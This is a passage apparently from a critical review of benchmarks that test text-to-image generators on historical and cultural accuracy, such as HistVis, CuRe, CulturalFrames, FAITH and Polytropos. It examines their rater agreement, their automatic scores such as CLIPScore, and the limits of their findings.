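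FLUX.1 overrepresented white people in all 20 categories of activity, by about 19 points in urban life and 68 in art. The gender results are contradictory. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić write that FLUX.1 tends to overrepresent men, and name art and agriculture among the clearest cases. But their appendix shows men underrepresented in art by 44 points, and women more overrepresented than men in 16 of the 20 categories. Either the text or the table must be wrong, so the gender results cannot be used as they stand.

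GPT-4o was instructed to estimate a global racial breakdown and not to focus on one region, such as Europe. The racial result therefore means that when a prompt named no place, FLUX.1 drew white people far more often than their estimated share of participants worldwide. This is useful evidence about a generator's defaults, but it doesn't make any single image wrong, since a white farmer in the 17th century is plausible.

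De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić only partly checked GPT-4o's estimates. They compared them with statistics from Our World in Data on education, agriculture and work since the 19th century, and the average error was 4.6 points. That comparison used continents instead of racial groups, and the estimates of Europe's share in the 19th century were off by 17 points. Nothing comparable exists for the 17th and 18th centuries. The face labels are also doubtful for early periods. A second classifier agreed with FairFace about race 91% of the time, but both were trained on photographs and could make the same mistakes on an engraving.

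Even a perfect baseline would not settle whether images should match it. One argument for historical plausibility is that a diverse picture of an institution hides whom it kept out. Google's Gemini incident of 2024 made this argument familiar. The opposing argument is that records, and estimates drawn from them, leave out people whom nobody thought worth recording, so images that match them repeat the omission. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić call this a dilemma, and they present plausibility as one measure among several, not a standard that images should meet. They also cite research by Andrew Shaw and colleagues suggesting that users are more receptive to diversity when an image's context is made clear.

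The disagreement is easier to handle when the prompt names a real event. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 756 groups of participants in historical events. GPT-4o labelled who took part, using passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and two people checked a sample and found about 93% of the labels correct. Asking DALL-E 3 for people "from diverse gender / racial groups" lowered its accuracy about which racial groups were present from 65% with the plain prompt to 57%. Adding retrieved facts about the event to that request raised accuracy to 69%.

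They describe this as improving accuracy while preserving diversity. However, the images made with the retrieved facts exceeded the historical number of racial groups by less than the plain ones did. Adding the facts seems to have mostly favoured historical accuracy over diversity, which is reasonable for a named event.

Generators also misrepresent people when the prompt doesn't ask for diversity. In *The Iconicity of the Generated Image*, van Noord and Garcia (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 for "Migrant Mother", Dorothea Lange's 1936 photograph. The images failed to show white people, which van Noord and Garcia attributed to stereotypes about the word "migrant". The example also shows that judging race from a face is unreliable, because the woman in the photograph, Florence Owens Thompson, came from a family that identified as Cherokee.

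There is no record against which to check an image of an unnamed person in an unnamed place. A museum can avoid much of the argument about accuracy by deciding which town and which people to show before it writes the prompt.

### Tests that name a place or an event

Prompts that name a place produce errors of their own. In *On the Historical Gaze of Generative AI*, Stjernholm, Eriksson and Mohammadi Norén (2025) used Stable Diffusion to generate scenes of Scandinavia in the 1930s and interpreted the images through close visual analysis. They report national stereotypes, anachronisms and an "algorithmic tourist gaze".

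Malmö University's *AI produces stereotypical and anachronistic images when portraying the past* describes tests that focused on 1936, which the researchers chose because it seemed an unspectacular year and they wanted to see how the model handled everyday life. A prompt for women talking on the phone produced black-and-white photographs of women in period clothing with mobile phones. Images of cyclists in Scandinavia almost always had Norwegian mountains in the background, although Denmark has no mountains. When asked to show a meeting of three famous writers that probably never took place, the model produced generic pictures with blurred faces.

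The most telling case is the model's image of the Danish writer Karen Blixen on safari. It showed a passive woman leaning against a car, but surviving photographs show Blixen taking an active part, including one of her shooting a lion. With these photographs, researchers can check what the image shows a person doing as well as the objects in it. HistVis has no equivalent comparison. However, Stjernholm and colleagues explored examples rather than counting errors, so their work shows that these errors happen but not how often.

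An earlier test used events from ancient Rome. Ströbel, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bringing Rome to Life*, took 20 scholarly texts on the Roman triumph, a victory procession, and the Lupercalia, a festival at which near-naked runners struck bystanders with strips of goat hide. They wrote five prompts from each text and made six images per prompt with DALL-E 3, or 600 in all. Twenty-one advanced history students rated how well images matched their prompts, from 1 to 5. Three multimodal language models rated the same images as model judges, that is, in place of people. These are the average scores for the 544 valid ratings:

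| Rater | Triumph | Lupercalia |
|---|---|---|
| History students | 3.46 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4o | 4.09 | 3.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.60 | 3.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.91 | 3.81 |

On average, the models gave higher scores than the students, except that Gemini gave lower scores to images of the Lupercalia. A worse problem is that GPT-4o's scores for individual images had almost no relation to the students'. When both had to choose the better of two images, they agreed 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The students may also have disagreed among themselves. Because of a wrong software setting, few images got more than one human rating, so Ströbel and colleagues couldn't calculate how far the students agreed.

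The question was also about the prompt rather than Rome. One prompt described the emperor Constantine in a chariot drawn by four elephants, as coins of 326 show him, but noted that no text confirms that such chariots were used. A student gave the result 4 out of 5, but that score doesn't show whether the actual procession looked like the image.

### Newer judges and newer generators

*TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026) contains 7,940 prompts that specify a time, including artworks from a given year, maps with the borders of a given date, and buildings before and after their demolition. Two people judged a sample of 500 images from five open generators released between 2022 and 2024. The best model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, followed the date or period in 46% of its images. FLUX.1-dev did so in 38%, although it made the cleanest images, 87% of which had no visible flaws. This is direct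 evidence that a polished image isn't more likely to be right about time. The averages also include seasons and the ages of animals, and the prompts leave out people, so the results provide little evidence about how models depict clothing or customs. Models used to judge images have improved since 2024, but they remain unreliable about dates.

Holtermann and colleagues then tried to replace the human judges with automated methods. CLIPScore, which measures how closely an image matches a text, did not correlate significantly with the judges' verdicts. GPT-5 did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 72%, compared with 48% for random guessing.

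There is much less evidence on generators from 2026. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), a general benchmark, includes a question on whether an image reflects "the iconic elements of a specific historical period". That wording could reward the stereotypes that HistVis was built to detect, since a sepia image of a street full of top hats is more iconic than an image of an ordinary street.

*ToolArtist* (2026) has a more demanding example, set in the Chilean port of Antofagasta in February 1891, where a businessman watches workers load saltpeter. A checklist named ten details that the image should contain. The developers' own system got five of them, and two rival systems got three and two. This is a single case, chosen by the developers of the winning system. Their image had workers in rough shirts, colonial masonry, a steam freighter, desert and morning mist, most of which would suit many desert ports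 of the time. The five details it missed mostly concerned the saltpeter trade: the iron cranes, the railway, the mine owner's formal dress, the signs of British merchant banks and the sacks of saltpeter.

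## Benchmarks for culturally specific objects, customs and rituals

The prompts in a cultural benchmark name a place, unlike the HistVis prompts, so people from that place can judge the images. Each benchmark has a fixed set of prompts and a fixed scoring method, so researchers can use it to compare image generators.

People who build a benchmark first choose which cultures to cover. They nearly always choose by country, because reference works are organised that way and recruitment websites record their members' nationality. They then find subjects in a source such as Wikimedia or the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs based on interviews with community members. They turn the subjects into prompts, recruit raters from each country and decide what to ask them. The wording of the question matters a great deal, because a Ghanaian could truthfully answer that a picture of dumplings might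 come from Ghana, and also that it doesn't show the Ghanaian dish named in the prompt.

Paying people to rate thousands of images is expensive, so researchers also look for automatic scores that could replace human ratings. They test a score by comparing its ranking of the images with the raters' ranking. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

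### How CLIPScore works and why clichés can raise it

CLIPScore is one of the most widely used automatic scores. CLIP turns the image into a list of numbers, $v$, and the prompt into another list of the same length, $t$. The score comes from the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

Because CLIP learned from captioned web pictures, an image scores well if it resembles the pictures that usually accompany the words in the prompt. If web pictures captioned "Iran" often show domes, a dome outside the window could raise the score of an image of an Iranian family dinner, even though the dome has nothing to do with the meal.

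CLIP also captures the relationships between words in a prompt poorly. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) gives the example of "elephant ant man", an Indonesian variant of rock-paper-scissors. CLIPScore was higher for an image containing actual elephants than for a more faithful one. In the paper's tests, scores of this type tended to rise as images became more exaggerated, while people's ratings of faithfulness fell.

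### Little-known objects

For *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) used Wikimedia's categories to collect 300 cultural artefacts from 64 countries, with 50 each for food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. They add information to the prompt in steps and see when the image improves.

One of the artefacts is banku, a type of dumpling from Ghana. A generator drew a bank when the prompt contained only the name, and a man when the country was added. It drew something like dumplings only when the prompt also described what banku was, and even then the image looked like a generic dumpling to a Ghanaian viewer. More detailed prompts improved DALL-E 3's images of a Greek amphora but not those of the jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot.

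Three raters from each country answered questions about images from three generators. These are the average answers on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Generator | Could be found in your country | Shows the named artefact | Resembles four real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.72 | 2.18 | 2.09 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 2.81 | 2.25 | 2.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.99 | 2.53 | 2.40 |

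All three generators did better at making something that could come from the country than at making the right thing, which is what flattening would produce. The table also shows little improvement from two years of development. In a public contest where people choose the better of two images, Stable Diffusion 3.5 would beat version 1.5 about 93% of the time, but its lead on the first question here is only 0.26 points.

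Three is a small number of raters for questions like these. One may have grown up with a dish that another has never seen, and a single rater who answers 5 instead of 1 raises an image's average by 1.33 points. Averages over hundreds of images are much more reliable than the score of any one artefact.

The automatic scores did worst when they compared an image with the name of the country. Across the three generators, their correlation with people's judgements of similarity to real photographs was between −0.04 and 0.12. Comparing the image with the artefact's name gave 0.35 to 0.44. Rege and colleagues proposed a score that also uses the category and country, which reached 0.39 to 0.44. They say their scores correlate much more strongly with people's judgements than earlier ones, but for similarity to real photographs the gain over using the name alone was at most 0.04. For judgements of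 whether an image could be found in the rater's country, no automatic score they tested had a correlation above 0.28.

They also describe a problem they call generative entanglement. A version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B gave especially high scores to Stable Diffusion models, which were trained on the same dataset. If a generator and a scoring model learned from the same mislabelled pictures, the scoring model may give high scores to the generator's mistakes.

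### Customs and unstated expectations

CulturalFrames, a benchmark by Nayak and colleagues, tests customs instead of objects, covering greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and important dates in ten countries. GPT-4o turned statements from the Cultural Atlas into short prompts, and the researchers kept the 983 that at least two of three people familiar with the culture approved. Four generators made 3,637 images from these prompts. The raters were nationals who were born in the country and spent most of their childhood there.

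Three raters gave each image 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched the prompt. When they deducted points, they had to say whether the image had failed an explicit expectation, stated in the prompt, or an implicit one. One example is the Hindu wedding without a sacred fire or priest. In an image of a Chinese family sharing Peking duck, the pancakes and condiments were missing, and the diners had forks and spoons. In another image, a Polish father taking the Christmas carp out of the bathtub wore a Santa Claus costume.

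Raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. About 30% of all ratings recorded a failure to meet explicit expectations and about 22% a failure to meet implicit ones, with some recording both. The paper's abstract gives higher failure rates, 68% for explicit expectations and 49% for implicit ones, because those are shares of the faulty cases only.

The two can also be hard to tell apart. One rater agreed that the couple seemed to be exchanging vows, but objected that a Hindu wedding doesn't happen like that. The example lists "exchanging vows" as an explicit failure, though the rater's complaint was about custom. The share of comments about things stated in the prompt also varied by country, from about two-thirds in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil to only about a third in Japan and Iran.

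GPT-Image had the highest average match, at 0.85, followed by Imagen 3 at 0.79, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at 0.66 and FLUX.1 dev at 0.63. Imagen 3 refused 290 prompts, mainly because of rules against showing children, so its average covers a different set of scenes.

Raters from the same country often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.32 for ratings of how well images matched the prompt. Nayak and colleagues had recruited at least 25 people per country to get varied views, which tends to lower agreement. The disagreement limits how closely any automatic score can match human ratings. The correlation between one person's ratings and another's was only 0.38, and the two best automatic scores, UnifiedReward and VIEScore, reached 0.31 and 0.30. CLIPScore consistently did poorly.

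That makes the best scores look almost as good as a person's, but VIEScore also gives written reasons, and these rarely matched the raters' complaints. Four language models rated the overlap between the two at 2.19 out of 5 on average. A program can rank images in roughly the right order without detecting an error such as a missing priest, which is a serious weakness for anyone who needs to know what to correct in a reconstruction.

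The researchers also tried to improve the images by having a language model add cultural details to the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country. The average VIEScore rose from 7.3 to 8.4 with the new images. This is promising but weak evidence, because VIEScore only loosely matches human judgement.

CulturalFrames is less informative about stereotypes. Raters flagged them in 10% to 16% of each generator's images, but this had little effect on the overall scores they gave. A sari in one picture of India isn't a stereotype, and because raters saw only one image per prompt from each generator, they also couldn't tell whether it would put one in every picture.

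### Scoring a social activity

Malakouti and colleagues tried to build a score that comes with reasons and penalises clichés. Their benchmark has 576 activities from 16 countries, including dances, games, greetings, meals and funerals. Six generators made more than 19,000 images.

For each activity, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash list what a viewer should expect to see. The lists cover the background, clothing, objects, actions and spatial layout, and include different valid ways of doing the same thing. GPT-4o then removes duplicates and errors. A vision-language model separately lists what the generated image shows, and a program measures how similar the items on the two lists are in meaning.

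Let $R$ be the list of expected items and $P$ the list of items found in the image. The similarity between found item $i$ and expected item $j$ is $s_{ij}$, and two items match if it exceeds a threshold, $\tau$. Alignment is the share of expected items that have a match in the image. Hallucination is the share of found items that have no match on the expected list:

$$\mathrm{ALIGN}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j\in R}\mathbb{1}\big[\max_i s_{ij}>\tau\big]\qquad \mathrm{HAL}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\mathbb{1}\big[\max_j s_{ij}\le\tau\big]$$

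The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers calculate both scores separately for background, clothing and so on, then take the average. The example below puts everything on one list to keep the arithmetic short.

Take an image of a family eating at home in Iran. All the items and numbers in this example are invented, except the threshold of 0.52, which the researchers used with one of their models. Suppose the expected list has six items: a sofreh (a cloth for serving meals) on the floor, a family sitting around it, rice and stew, flatbread, everyday modern clothes, and a carpeted living room. The model finds five things in the image:

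| Found in the image | Closest expected item | Similarity | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth spread on the floor | Sofreh on the floor | 0.74 | Yes |
| People sitting around the cloth | Family sitting around the sofreh | 0.71 | Yes |
| Platter of rice | Rice and stew | 0.63 | Yes |
| Long embroidered robes | Everyday modern clothes | 0.38 | No |
| Giant domes outside the window | Carpeted living room | 0.21 | No |

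Three of the six expected items have a match, so alignment is 0.5. Two of the five found items have no match, so hallucination is 0.4.

Exaggeration needs a comparison with real photographs. A language model lists stereotypes that a generator might overuse, and an automatic score $f(I,d)$ measures how strongly stereotype $d$ appears in image $I$. The average for real photographs of the activity is $\bar f(d)$. For $N$ generated images, $I_1$ to $I_N$, the formula takes the largest excess in each image and averages the results:

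$$\mathrm{EXAG}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_d\Big[\max\big(0,\ f(I_n,d)-\bar f(d)\big)\Big]$$

If the score for "giant domes" is 0.35 in the image and 0.15 in real photographs, the excess is 0.20. If "exaggerated calligraphy" scores 0.25 and 0.20, its excess is 0.05. The larger figure counts, so exaggeration is 0.20. The overall faithfulness score, FAITH, is the average of alignment, 1 minus hallucination and 1 minus exaggeration:

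$$\mathrm{FAITH}=\frac{0.5+0.6+0.8}{3}\approx 0.63$$

Diversity only makes sense for several images of the same activity. One measure looks at how evenly the expected items appear, where $q(d)$ is item $d$'s share of all the appearances. The other is the alignment of the whole set minus the average alignment of a single image:

$$\mathrm{DDIV}=-\frac{1}{\log|R|}\sum_{d\in R,\ q(d)>0} q(d)\log q(d)\qquad \mathrm{SDIV}=\mathrm{ALIGN}_N-\overline{\mathrm{ALIGN}_1}$$

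With the first image alone, three items each have a share of one-third, so DDIV is $\log 3/\log 6\approx 0.61$ and SDIV is 0. If a second image shows the sofreh, the rice and the flatbread, the sofreh and the rice have shares of one-third each, and the seated family and the flatbread one-sixth each, so DDIV rises to about 0.74. Together the images cover four of the six items (0.67), compared with three (0.5) for each image alone, so SDIV is about 0.17.

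The hallucination score can count correct items as errors. If the family had a samovar, a metal urn for making tea, and the language models hadn't listed it, the samovar would count as a hallucination. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the image is wrong. The lists seem good, since people from seven countries judged about 90% of the expected items correct and only 26 of 378 raters reported that something was missing, but raters are more likely to notice a wrong item than a missing one.

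Even an image with nothing right in it would get an overall FAITH score of about 0.33, as long as it had no stereotypes. It would get 0 for alignment, 1 for hallucination and 0 for exaggeration, which gives $(0+0+1)/3$. The six generators averaged between 0.52 and 0.61, so differences of a few hundredths are larger than they look.

The researchers found the real photographs for comparison through Google and kept the five with the highest CLIPScore for each prompt. They themselves argue that CLIPScore favours clichés, so these photographs may contain more domes than ordinary ones do. That would make the generated images seem less exaggerated than they are.

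Two raters from each of 11 countries judged images from three of the generators. These are the correlations with their ratings of faithfulness:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | −0.08 |
| VQAScore | 0.14 |
| PickScore | 0.15 |
| InternVL3 as a model judge | 0.20 |
| FAITH, with InternVL3 listing what it sees | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o as a model judge | 0.48 |
| A second person | 0.58 |

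In a breakdown by generator, CLIPScore's average correlation was −0.05. FAITH's correlation was 0.47, more than double the baselines' 0.20, and the abstract describes this 0.27-point difference as 27%. Alignment alone reached 0.41, so most of the improvement came from using lists and less from penalising hallucination and exaggeration. Asking GPT-4o for a mark out of five worked just as well as the whole procedure, but people can read the lists and see that the robes and the domes are the problem.

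Malakouti and colleagues conclude that generators are consistently more faithful to the Global North than to the Global South. FAITH scores were 0.04 to 0.05 higher for the North with every generator, but the human ratings support the conclusion less clearly. They averaged 3.28 out of 5 for the North and 3.04 for the South, and the United States, at 3.96, accounts for most of the gap. The other northern countries, France, Germany and Spain, average 3.12, compared with 3.08 for the seven southern countries. Nigeria and Brazil scored higher than all three European countries. Raters in different countries may also use the scale differently, so these figures are better evidence of an advantage for the United States than of a general divide.

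### What happens when users edit the image

People who get a poor first image usually ask the program to fix it, and *Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, IASEAI conference, 2026) tested whether this helps. The study used five families of open models and prompts about China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. The prompts covered 36 subjects, from houses and dances to staple foods, in traditional, modern and unspecified versions.

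When the prompt named no country, the models' images were most similar to those generated for the United States, scoring 0.892 on a measure of similarity between sets of images. They also tended to look modern in all five models. The images for China and Korea were almost as similar to each other, at 0.888, and those for Kenya and Nigeria scored 0.864. Users who leave out the country will therefore tend to get American-looking images, and users who name Korea may get images that could pass for Chinese.

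In the editing test, a model changed an image to represent its subject in a chosen country, then applied the same request to each result, for five edits in all. CLIPScore stayed level or rose slightly while ratings from reviewers in that country fell sharply, so a user who relied on CLIPScore would have kept editing as the image got worse.

Some of that fall may be due to poorer image quality, since repeated editing can blur or distort a picture. The human rating averages one mark for image quality and one for cultural representation. Reporting the two marks separately would show how much each contributed to the fall.

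Seo and colleagues also built a scoring method that retrieves Wikipedia text, turns it into yes-or-no questions and has a vision-language model answer them. The scores fell along with the human ratings. When reviewers saw the original and three edited versions together, the scores matched their choice of best image 73.8% of the time and worst image 83.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. However, if reviewers usually chose the original as best and the fifth edit as worst, a rule that always picked those two would also do well.

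In another test, the models had to restyle a scene for a different country. They tended to change the colours and add generic props but leave the context and period unchanged. Similarly, in heritage work, a model asked to redo a picture of one temple in the style of another could change the colours but keep the original architecture.

### Values in scenes that name no values

An image can also misrepresent how people treat each other. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, examined this with prompts that don't specify how the people behave toward each other. One prompt describes a teacher and students communicating in a classroom. A fitting image could show the teacher lecturing while the students raise their hands, or leaning in to listen to one of them, and these suggest different attitudes to authority.

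The researchers adapted 2,773 such scenarios from an existing set of questions about social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. They translated the English prompts into Chinese, Thai and Hindi, and varied the country separately by adding sentences like "Set the scene in China". Their experiments used 960 scenarios and six systems, including newer ones such as FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4.0.

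Three models look for visual evidence of each value in an image, and three models check whether the evidence is really there and supports that value. A value counts if at least two of the checkers accept it. For two opposite values, A and B, the score is

$$S=\frac{a-b}{a+b+m}$$

where $a$ is the number of images that support only A, $b$ the number that support only B, and $m$ the number that support both. Suppose 30 of 100 images support only equality, 10 only hierarchy, 10 both and 50 neither. The score is then $20/50=0.4$ in favour of equality. The 50 images with no evidence drop out, so a strong score can come from a small part of the sample.

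The output of all six systems leaned towards the same side of every dimension, including equality over hierarchy, the individual over the group and enjoyment over restraint. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese didn't reverse any of these leanings. Setting the scene in China instead of the United States changed their strength more than their direction. On a sample of images, the model judges agreed with human reviewers 82.92% of the time.

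Ventura and colleagues had found that the language of a prompt changes which culture an image seems to show. Together, the two results suggest that a generator can change the clothes and the building without much changing how the people behave. That would be a serious error in a reconstruction of a court audience or a traditional school, but these prompts weren't historical, and nobody has yet tested this on heritage scenes.

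The finding is less certain because Hofstede's dimensions describe national averages and are themselves disputed, and because some values are easier to draw than others. A smiling group clearly suggests enjoyment, but restraint is hard to show. The researchers designed the scenarios so that a single image could show the difference between the two values, but without photographs or human drawings for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the preference comes from the generators and how much from the medium.

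### Hungarian heritage and epistemic cultural flattening

In *Homogenised Heritage*, an issue of the journal Disegno on AI and Central Europe, Brigitta Iványi-Bitter, Tibor Bacsi and Szilárd Szakács propose the term "epistemic cultural flattening" for the process in which an image stays coherent and polished while the details that tie it to a particular culture become harder to recognise. The definition includes polish because a polished image makes people more likely to accept the generic version as a record of the real thing.

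One study had people rate images for cultural fit, stylistic accuracy and technical quality, each from 1 to 7. Four generators made about 900 images of architecture, fine art and folk art, and the results cover eight countries. Raters familiar with each culture also saw two reference pictures from search engines. In one example, all four generators' images of the Museum of Fine Arts in Budapest got 2 for cultural fit, 2 for style and 4 for technical quality.

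For the 87 Hungarian images, the article reports an average of 4.22 for technical quality and 1.92 for cultural fit. But its cultural fit averages for the four generators range from 2.49 to 2.78, and if these come from the same ratings, the overall average can't be lower than all of them. Using the generator averages, the gap between technical quality and cultural fit would be about 1.4 to 1.7 points instead of 2.3. The images score higher on technical quality either way, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

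Images for countries with plenty of online material, such as France and the United States, got better ratings than those for Hungary, Bangladesh and Thailand. The difference was 0.43 standard deviations for cultural fit, 0.64 for stylistic accuracy and 0.47 for technical quality. The Disegno article treats this as support for its concept of epistemic cultural flattening. However, the concept refers to a gap between technical quality and cultural fit, and both were lower by similar amounts for the second group. Only the result for style suggests that flattening in particular affects poorly documented cultures more.

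Each culture had about three raters, and Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.20 and 0.29. According to the article, this supports only broad claims about direction.

Its list of six recurring failures may be more useful than the averages, because a curator can check an image for each one without calculating anything. A Hungarian street can become a generic "European" old town. Embroidery can keep its general look but lose the structure of its motifs and stitches. A local term can be reduced to a broader category, so that a guba, a shaggy woollen coat, becomes just a coat. Images can also mix periods, as in the anachronism tests. A prompt for a named painting can produce a different picture in the style of the time, and a prompt for a named building can produce a plausible façade that nobody could identify.

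### A generator constrained by structured knowledge

Most of these benchmarks judge a finished image. *KG-GAN* (Song, 2026) tries to prevent the errors during generation, for use in Chinese-language classes at vocational colleges. The system uses a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact records how two things are related, such as a vessel and the ritual it belongs to. The graph contains 12,843 facts from textbooks, classical texts and research literature. It can also contain rules, such as one that excludes people below a certain rank from a ceremony.

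The image model is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network, the generator, makes images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the generator to improve. Song gives the generator information from the knowledge graph along with the text prompt. The discriminator also has a second branch that checks "semantic consistency", and this branch uses the same cosine as CLIPScore:

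$$S_{\text{sem}}=1-\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

The training includes this penalty, with a weight of 0.8. Song reports that the cosine between image and description was about 0.85 with the knowledge graph and about 0.65 without it, and takes this as evidence of a better grasp of cultural meaning. But the system was trained to raise this number, so a high value mainly shows that the training worked. The value is also suspiciously high. In *CuRe*, a similar score using OpenAI's CLIP averaged about 0.20 to 0.23 for six ordinary generators. Unless Song scaled the numbers differently, the generator may have learned to produce images that CLIP scores highly. CLIP can misread a prompt for a hand game as one for elephants, so it is unlikely to detect a ritual vessel in the wrong place.

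The other main results are more credible than those based on CLIP alone, because three experts labelled the objects in the images. Of these objects, 89.7% to 92.1% matched the knowledge graph, as did 86.9% to 88.6% of the relations between them. However, the same graph had guided the generator, which makes the results partly circular. If the graph assigned a vessel to the wrong ceremony, the image would repeat the mistake and still count as a match. A fairer test would have the experts judge the images against sources that Song hadn't used to build the graph.

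The test animations included the game from the Orchid Pavilion, in which wine cups float down a winding stream. Song measured how smoothly the animations moved from one frame to the next, but a smooth animation could still show the guests composing verses in the wrong order. Giving a generator explicit rules is a good idea because captions leave out turn-taking and rank, but these measurements don't yet show that it works.

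### Are countries too coarse?

Nearly all of these tests define cultures by country, although a country can contain many cultures. India has many kinds of wedding, and a rater from Delhi may know little about a temple ritual in Kerala. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that using countries can overlook minorities and diasporas, and Rege and colleagues would like to include religion and language in future. The Hungarian benchmark also confuses culture with country when it asks for a "Kalotaszeg folk costume from Hungary", since Kalotaszeg is a Hungarian-speaking region in what is now Romania.

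Grouping people by nationality is usually defended on practical grounds, because researchers can recruit by it, compare countries under the same conditions and still find large errors. This defence is convincing for the worst failures. A picture of a bank is wrong for the Ghanaian dish banku however the recipe varies within Ghana, and few people in any part of China would eat Peking duck with a fork and spoon. Low agreement between raters doesn't undermine these findings, because they don't depend on half-point differences in ratings.

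The defence is weaker for images that are nearly right. If one rater objects to a priest's position and another accepts it, the first may have noticed a mistake, or the two may come from places with different customs. Averaging their marks doesn't show which explanation is correct, and it may hide the opinion of the only rater who knows the ritual. This is a reason to write the criteria with the community concerned.

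Country labels can also encourage clichés. One rater complained that they couldn't tell whether the duck restaurant was in Shanghai, but many real restaurants in Shanghai would fail that test. The easiest way for a developer to satisfy such raters is to add a skyline, a flag or a row of red lanterns. Malakouti and colleagues count red lanterns among the exaggerations in images of people eating in China, so adding lanterns could raise an image's score on one benchmark and lower it on another.

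## Comparisons with museum objects and measured 3D models

A picture of a particular vase in a museum has to match that vase, whereas a restaurant in Shanghai can be drawn correctly in many ways. When the original survives, researchers can photograph or measure it and compare it directly with the generated version, instead of relying on what raters expect a typical example to look like.

Assessors can compare an AI-generated image with a museum object to check whether it shows that particular object or only the same type of object. People may recognise an image as a Chinese landscape even if it lacks the trees, rocks and inscriptions of the album it is meant to reproduce. Such an image can still pass a test that checks only whether people recognise the type.

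### Redrawing museum objects from descriptions

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polytropos*, tested this with 374 ceramics, paintings, sculptures and metal objects from the Metropolitan Museum and the Getty Museum in Los Angeles. The test has four steps:

1. A vision-language model sees photographs of an object and some of its catalogue data, and writes a short museum-style description. Five models did this for all 374 objects. For 230 of them, the researchers also had descriptions by the museums' curators.
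2. OpenAI's image generator draws the object from the description alone, without seeing a photograph.
3. GPT-4.1-mini, the recogniser, sees only the drawing and names the culture that the object comes from.
4. Another language model decides whether that answer agrees with the museum's catalogue.

For comparison, the recogniser also named the culture from the original photographs. It was right for 52.14% of them, slightly less often than for the drawings (54.55% to 59.09%, depending on which model had written the descriptions).

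The results were very different when the recogniser was asked whether it recognised the specific museum object. It answered yes for 2.67% of the photographs and 0.49% of the drawings. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models' descriptions convey which culture an object comes from but not which specific object it is.

The second half of that conclusion is probably right, but these percentages are weak evidence for it. Most of the claimed identities were wrong or too vague to check, and the catalogues confirmed them for only three of the 374 photographs and one of the 1,821 drawings. If GPT-4.1-mini can't identify a real jug from its photograph, it won't identify the jug from even a perfect drawing. A better test would be to show the drawing beside photographs of the real jug and several similar ones, and ask which jug it depicts.

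### How a better average hides individual losses

The best result came from descriptions by GPT-4.1-mini, which also served as the recogniser. These are the numbers of objects whose culture it named correctly:

| | Drawing recognised | Drawing not recognised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph recognised | 170 | 25 | 195 |
| Photograph not recognised | 51 | 128 | 179 |
| Total | 221 | 153 | 374 |

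The number of objects whose culture was recognisable rose from 195 to 221, a gain of 26 objects or 6.95 percentage points. However, the drawing made the culture of 51 objects recognisable and that of 25 others unrecognisable, so the result changed for 76 objects, or 20.3%. This share ranged from 16% to 21% across the five models. A museum that looked only at the average would see an improvement and miss the 25 objects that became unrecognisable.

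The 51 gains aren't necessarily improvements either. If the recogniser can place a drawing but not the real object, the drawing may be more typical of the culture than the object is. Jiang and colleagues favour this explanation, suggesting that a describer who knows only the general type of object fills in the missing details from a typical example.

A simpler explanation for some of the gains is that the describing models saw catalogue data that sometimes named an object's culture, while the photographs came without this information. The data named the culture for 328 of the 750 objects in the collection from which the 374 came. A model could copy "Japanese" into its description, and the generator could then draw something obviously Japanese.

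The size of the improvement is also uncertain. For three of the five models, it was too small to rule out chance. The recogniser is also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. It named the culture correctly for 195 of the same 374 photographs, but for 216 when the prompt also asked for the title, period, origin and maker. That difference of 21 is almost as large as the best model's gain. Each description produced only one drawing, so nobody knows how many outcomes would change if the generator drew the same text again.

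### Curators' descriptions

With the curators' descriptions, the recogniser placed 120 of the 230 drawings correctly, compared with 122 of the photographs. It placed 27 objects correctly only from the photograph and 25 only from the drawing. With the five models' descriptions of the same objects, it placed 21 to 27 correctly only from the photograph and 25 to 35 only from the drawing. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that models add more of what is typical of an object's type than curators do.

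The difference is at most ten objects, and one model gained as many as the curators. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models. The generator rejected 42 of their 1,150 descriptions for safety reasons, and these count as failures. It rejected none of the curators' descriptions, because the selection rules generally excluded objects whose museum text the generator had rejected.

Curators' descriptions seemed to point to particular objects more often than the models' did. Another language model marked the specific object as recognised for 32.61% of the curators' descriptions and 7.83% to 13.04% of the models'. Checks against the catalogues confirmed far fewer of these identifications, 9.57% for the curators and 4.35% to 7.39% for the models, so the curators' real advantage is much smaller than the unchecked figures suggest.

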